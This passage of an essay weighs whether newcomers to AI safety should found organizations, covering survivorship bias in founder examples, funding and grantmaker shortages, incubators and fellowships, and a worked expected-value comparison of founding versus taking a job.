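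The pressure can also lead an organization to speed up AI. Habryka's example is startups that sell training environments, the simulated tasks AI companies use to train their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with roughly 150 organizations he counted as promoting AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

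One researcher defended the environments, arguing that training models to lie less and respect security rules would make real misalignment easier to spot. Habryka was willing to consider such cases, but expected most products to resemble an exercise in navigating Wikipedia that its makers promote as a cure for false answers but that really just makes models more capable. A founder needs the technical knowledge to tell the two kinds apart and the willingness to turn down a large customer.

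Hobbhahn addressed a different version of this worry in 2023. He argued that an organization with less than about $50 million couldn't train models near the frontier anyway, and that funders could choose leaders who had shown they cared about safety for the right reasons. His first point doesn't cover companies that supply the frontier developers, which can start with far less money. His second is hard to apply to newcomers, who have had little time to show why they care about safety.

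Outreach can also do harm. Someone who had helped with recruiting workshops in 2018–2020 said the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was to convince a person with little interest in AI safety, who then quit their job and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd said he shared this fear. He estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier companies, which is low, but MATS selects its fellows far more carefully than a new program could.

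The last objection is dilution, the worry that rapid growth lowers the quality of the field. Kidd admits in his post that he doesn't really understand this worry, since grantmakers and programs can raise their standards. Habryka replied that filtering changes how people behave. In his view, rejected applicants feel that the field owes them something, some learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and every signal of talent becomes less reliable. Kidd said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants even though MATS had raised its bar for four years, but he allowed that the pressure might come with time.

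Other commenters added that selection takes up skilled people's time and that newcomers learn less when their peers are weaker. Founders matter more here than individual researchers because they decide whom to hire and what those hires learn to regard as good work. A weak researcher at a strong organization will probably improve or leave, but a weak founder's whole team may pick up the founder's mistakes.

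### The missing failures

The best-known figure on newcomers who become founders is Kidd's estimate, given in reply to a commenter, that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. Kidd had only given a short talk in each program and invited interested fellows to chat, and he expected that most of the founders had already wanted to start something. So the figure doesn't show that encouragement produces founders.

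The figure shows even less about whether they should have founded anything. The "something" they founded could be a large organization or a small project. The figure also doesn't separate people who founded straight after MATS from those who first worked elsewhere for three years, and only the first group founded early. It doesn't include a failure rate either.

The cohort that included Hobbhahn and Hoogland had 58 fellows. If it matched Kidd's average, about six of them founded something, including these two, who are the usual examples. The other four might be running good organizations that few people have heard of, or their organizations might have closed within a year. Advice based only on Hobbhahn and Hoogland suffers from survivorship bias because it leaves out founders who may have failed.

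Manifund's case for Timaeus has the same weakness. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. But this counts a later funder's money as the return, and the 20% is Manifund's own guess. Manifund also picked Timaeus with hindsight and repeats the figure in an appeal for donations. The calculation doesn't measure how much safer anyone is as a result, or how a typical first grant to newcomers turned out.

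Nanda's evidence is incomplete too. He found experienced co-founders at organizations that had gone well, but many that went badly may also have had them. To learn whether experience helps, we would need to compare success rates with and without experienced co-founders. Hobbhahn's praise for Hoogland in 2023 is better evidence in one respect, because he gave it before anyone knew how Timaeus would do. But he named Kaarel's work on DLK as equally promising, and that project hasn't become a standard example.

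Even with a full list of organizations, people would disagree about which ones had succeeded. Kidd named seven that Halcyon Futures, an incubator, had helped to launch, and said he was particularly excited about its work. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the rest. Counting the organizations that survive would avoid this dispute, but it would treat every organization that keeps its donors happy as a success.

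For a newcomer, the most important comparison is between founders and similar people who took jobs. MATS lists three notable alumni from that winter's cohort: Hobbhahn, Hoogland and a researcher named Asa. Asa is listed for research papers on situational awareness in language models and on the "reversal curse". Hobbhahn and Hoogland impressed mentors and donors before they had organizations, so they would probably have done well as employees too. Nobody has estimated how much more they achieved by founding.

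## How to try founding at limited cost

Newcomers can limit what they would lose by failing as founders, even though they can't look up their odds of success. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people use independent funding to work together for about half a year and see whether they work well as a team and find a good agenda. If so, they can make the arrangement permanent; otherwise, they disband with "no hard feelings".

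### Choosing a problem

A founder can look for a problem that no existing team covers or extend an agenda that someone else started. Lists of uncovered problems are easy to find. Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists software that detects attempts to steal an AI model, technology for verifying international AI treaties, and a better system for reporting AI incidents, among other projects. In May 2026 he added a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. A funder already wants these projects, so the founder doesn't have to argue that the problem matters. But most need expertise that few newcomers have. Someone may also have started on them since, so it is worth asking the funder first.

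Extending an existing agenda is easier to do well, especially if the team starts with a replication, as Hobbhahn suggests. A team reproducing a published experiment finds out within weeks whether it can do the work, because it knows roughly what the result should be. The original researchers can also help more easily because they know the experiment. But the field gains little if another team would have done the same extension a few months later.

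Founders should at least know who else is doing the same thing. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, ran its first program in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven organizations. Two of them, Lyra Research and a company that hadn't yet announced its name, were building AI agents to automate safety research. The field may well have room for both, but each should be able to explain how its work would differ from the other's.

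### Finding a co-founder

The most useful co-founder has the experience the newcomer lacks. For a research organization, that usually means years of research experience, since Nanda could think of hardly any that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. An engineer who has managed teams needs a co-founder with research experience, and a researcher who has never managed anyone may need one with management experience.

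Hobbhahn thinks many people won't start an organization themselves but would quickly join one if somebody else committed to it. This is probably truer of other newcomers than of senior researchers with good jobs. If no senior researcher will join, the next best option is to find one who agrees to meet the team at a fixed time each week and is willing to say if its project is bad.

Many founders end up without a co-founder. At least seven of Catalyze's eleven organizations listed a single founder. One of Hobbhahn's readers in 2023, who had worked full-time on interpretability for about four months, had applied unsuccessfully to a few incubators and venture funds and thought a co-founder would have improved some of the applications. Fellowships are good places to find one, because two people can do a small project together before they depend on each other for a living. Cadenza Labs, the group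 in which Kaarel led research, formed this way during MATS.

### Six months, and when to stop

A short trial needs little administration. Hobbhahn thinks operations aren't that important for a handful of people trying something out for six months. The *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources for new AI safety organizations, includes SparkWell, a fiscal sponsor that gives nonprofit projects a temporary home while they test their ideas.

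A team with six months of funding has less than six months to work before it must decide what to do next. Another of Hobbhahn's readers waited about ten weeks for the Long-Term Future Fund to reject an application. If the next grant decision takes that long, a team with 26 weeks of funding has 16 weeks to produce something worth showing before it has to apply.

Hobbhahn doesn't explain what should count as failure. Founders should write down their own criteria before they start, because after several months they will easily find reasons to continue. Lyra Research, for example, asked for $100,000 for six months and aimed to have AI agents replicate a complex recent paper within the first three months, without access to the original code. Anyone can check whether that happened, whereas a goal like "advance interpretability" would let the team continue whatever the results.

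A team with Lyra's target might agree on rules like these:

- **Grow** if the replication works, at least two outside researchers want to use the tools, and a funder will pay for another year.
- **Stop** if the replication hasn't worked by week 16 and nobody on the team can name the specific obstacle.
- **Take jobs** if the replication works but nobody outside wants the tools. The team can evidently do research but has probably picked the wrong problem, and the replication is a good work sample for applications.

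Donors can like useless work, so someone outside the team should judge the results, ideally a researcher who gains nothing if the organization continues. The founders should also agree on what happens if one of them gets a good job offer in month three. They give up little by trying only if each is free to leave, but a two-person team ends when either founder leaves.

### Seed money in 2023 and 2026

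In 2023 Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months, which comes to $100,000 to $200,000 per person-year. In the same post he suggested $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including salary, compute and office space. He thought funders who hesitated to back a new organization might still pay for a preliminary working group.

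Cotra's higher bar for new organizations partly reflected Open Philanthropy's limited staffing. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and she had put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. Open Philanthropy also had no settled policy on seeding research organizations, so each proposal took a lot of senior staff time. A capable newcomer could therefore fail to get funding for reasons unrelated to the project.

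By 2026 there was far more money, but still too few people to give it out. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May, Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. His colleagues were increasingly seeking out founders themselves, and had closed a call for proposals to free up staff for this.

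Some readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. One estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which sounds manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could work in the field if funded was more relevant. The reply is convincing for new organizations, because finding a founder and shaping a project take much more time than renewing a grant to a group the funder knows.

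The shortage is particularly bad for small teams. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million a year gives out about $130,000 per working day. At that rate, a $300,000 grant to a new team justifies a little over two days of attention, and checking an unknown newcomer could easily take longer. Coefficient Giving can act very fast when it already trusts the founder. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, just 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could set up an institute.

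Newcomers can apply to Project Tailwind. To find candidates for it, Coefficient Giving also employs talent scouts, pays for successful referrals and holds pitch days with other organizations. It invites promising candidates to send a proposal with their track record, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after that. Applying takes little effort, but Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission, so it makes sense for newcomers to continue with other plans while they wait.

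Smaller funders suit a six-month trial better. EA Funds, a charity that pools donations, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund typically makes grants below $150,000 and accepts that most of them will achieve little or nothing. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. At Hobbhahn's lower rate, that would pay one person for three months, a much smaller trial than he had in mind. The new fund is starting with about $1 million, enough for only six grants of $150,000 unless it raises more.

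Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on two IPOs. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, late November 2026). But the shareholders still have to sell, decide to give and find someone to vet the recipients, and vetting is already the bottleneck.

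Chen also asks how badly safety funding would suffer if the leading AI companies lost something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude estimated a 10% chance of this, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. So founders should plan the trial around money they already have. A crash would also threaten jobs at established nonprofits with the same donors, so the risk of one isn't much of a reason to prefer a job there.

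### Fellowships and incubators for founders

In autumn 2026 MATS first ran its Founding & Field-Building track, which gave fellows ten weeks to build and launch something new, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. Fellows got $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute, and MATS covered housing, meals and travel. The track is close to the cheap trial Hobbhahn described, except that fellows don't have to raise the money first.

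The MATS track didn't require experience in AI safety, but some mentors wanted a lot of experience elsewhere. One mentor welcomed people from a wide range of backgrounds, offered two half-hour meetings a week and expected fellows to spend the first week or two deciding what to do. The incubator Halcyon wanted strong technical skills and knowledge of the field from people building products, and at least five years of relevant work from generalists. MATS lists several Coefficient Giving staff as mentors, so some fellows could show their work to a possible funder every week. The ten-week program ended on December 4, so it is too early to know which projects will last.

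The Generator Residency, run by the nonprofit Kairos and the Berkeley research center Constellation, requires less commitment. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first group, who took part for three months. Some worked on projects such as a shared directory of talent and workshops for professionals entering the field. Others worked as chiefs of staff at new organizations, which is a good way to see founders' daily work without founding an organization.

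Incubators differ mainly in how much founders must work out before applying. Catalyze helps people choose a problem, find co-founders and meet funders, and pays them a stipend. In 2024 it was also forming a group of donors to give new nonprofits about $50,000 to $300,000, according to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*. Seldon Lab invests in teams that build infrastructure for AI security and oversight. It planned to take five to ten teams into its San Francisco program from January to April 2026.

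Constellation used to run an incubator that accepted people who didn't yet have an idea. Its new Founders Residency, which starts in January 2027, is for founders who have already tested their plan with people who know the area. Constellation will give three to six teams six months of office space, help with hiring, and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. It takes no equity but provides no funding, and it expects most teams to already have some. A newcomer would normally apply after a successful trial.

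The published results are mostly about money. Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations by March 2026, and most had raised six- or seven-figure sums, according to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Seldon's first batch raised more than $10 million in total, and Seldon Lab adds that its companies sold products to Anthropic and xAI. Sales are a better sign than fundraising because they show that somebody wanted the product, but they don't show that it made AI safer. The totals also leave out how many organizations closed.

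Adding these results together would count some organizations twice. Luthien, which builds tools for keeping untrustworthy AI models under control, went through Catalyze's first program and pitched at Seldon's second demo day more than a year later. TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware, had support from Catalyze and three other backers. If it does well, all four can reasonably cite its success, but nobody can tell how much each contributed.

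*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a "hidden trap" for newcomers who hope to enter the field through incubators. Incubators and funders want founders with credibility, which founders usually gain through the same selective research programs as everyone else. The entry requirements partly support this. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* aimed to bring together strong safety researchers and entrepreneurs with a strong track record. Constellation asks for references and says that founders often test their plans in other programs or fellowships first.

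Some programs also accept credentials from outside the field. Luthien's founder had worked as a machine learning engineer for more than ten years, and TamperSec's had spent a decade in product development. Incubators are therefore hardest to get into for recent graduates who couldn't get a fellowship, and are unlikely to be easier for them than the route they are trying to avoid. Catalyze's pilot had more than 200 applicants for its eleven organizations, according to Longterm Wiki.

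### A worked comparison

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a newcomer can look for a job or found an organization with four colleagues, and count one person's useful work as 1. Looking for a job is then worth *q*, the chance of getting a useful one. Founding is worth

*p*(1 + 4*c*),

where *p* is the chance that the organization does useful work and *c* is the share of each colleague's work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

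If *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5, founding is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is better than looking for a job unless the newcomer has at least a 90% chance of getting a useful one. If the founder is equally good but *c* is only 0.1, because nearly all the colleagues would have found useful work anyway, founding is worth 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. A newcomer with an even chance of getting a useful job should then look for the job.

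Hobbhahn's 2023 argument assumes that *c* is high. For a team of MATS alumni it is probably closer to 0.2, since 80% of earlier fellows went on to work on AI safety. Founding is then worth 0.54 if *p* is still 0.3, compared with a *q* of perhaps 0.8 for the job. The organization would need at least a 44% chance of doing useful work to match the job. These estimates are very rough, because the 80% may include people who founded something, and some of their jobs may not have been useful. For five experienced engineers whom no safety organization will hire, *c* is much higher and *q* much lower.

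A *p* of 0.3 may also be too high. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that, of the low tens of new organizations each year, perhaps only a few have a real impact. If that means 3 out of 20, *p* is 0.15 and even the favorable case falls to 0.45.

The formula leaves out harm and mentors' time. If the organization also has a 10% chance of undoing as much good as five useful people would do, the expected loss is 0.5, and the 0.9 falls to 0.4. A senior researcher who spends half a day a week advising the team gives up a tenth of their own work, which is a further loss of 0.3 if that work is worth three times a newcomer's. Employees need supervision as well, so mentoring time should be subtracted from both sides.

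Skills could matter more than either. If the first year makes someone 20% more productive for the next five years, that adds 1 to the value of whichever route they took, which is more than the total value of founding in the favorable case.
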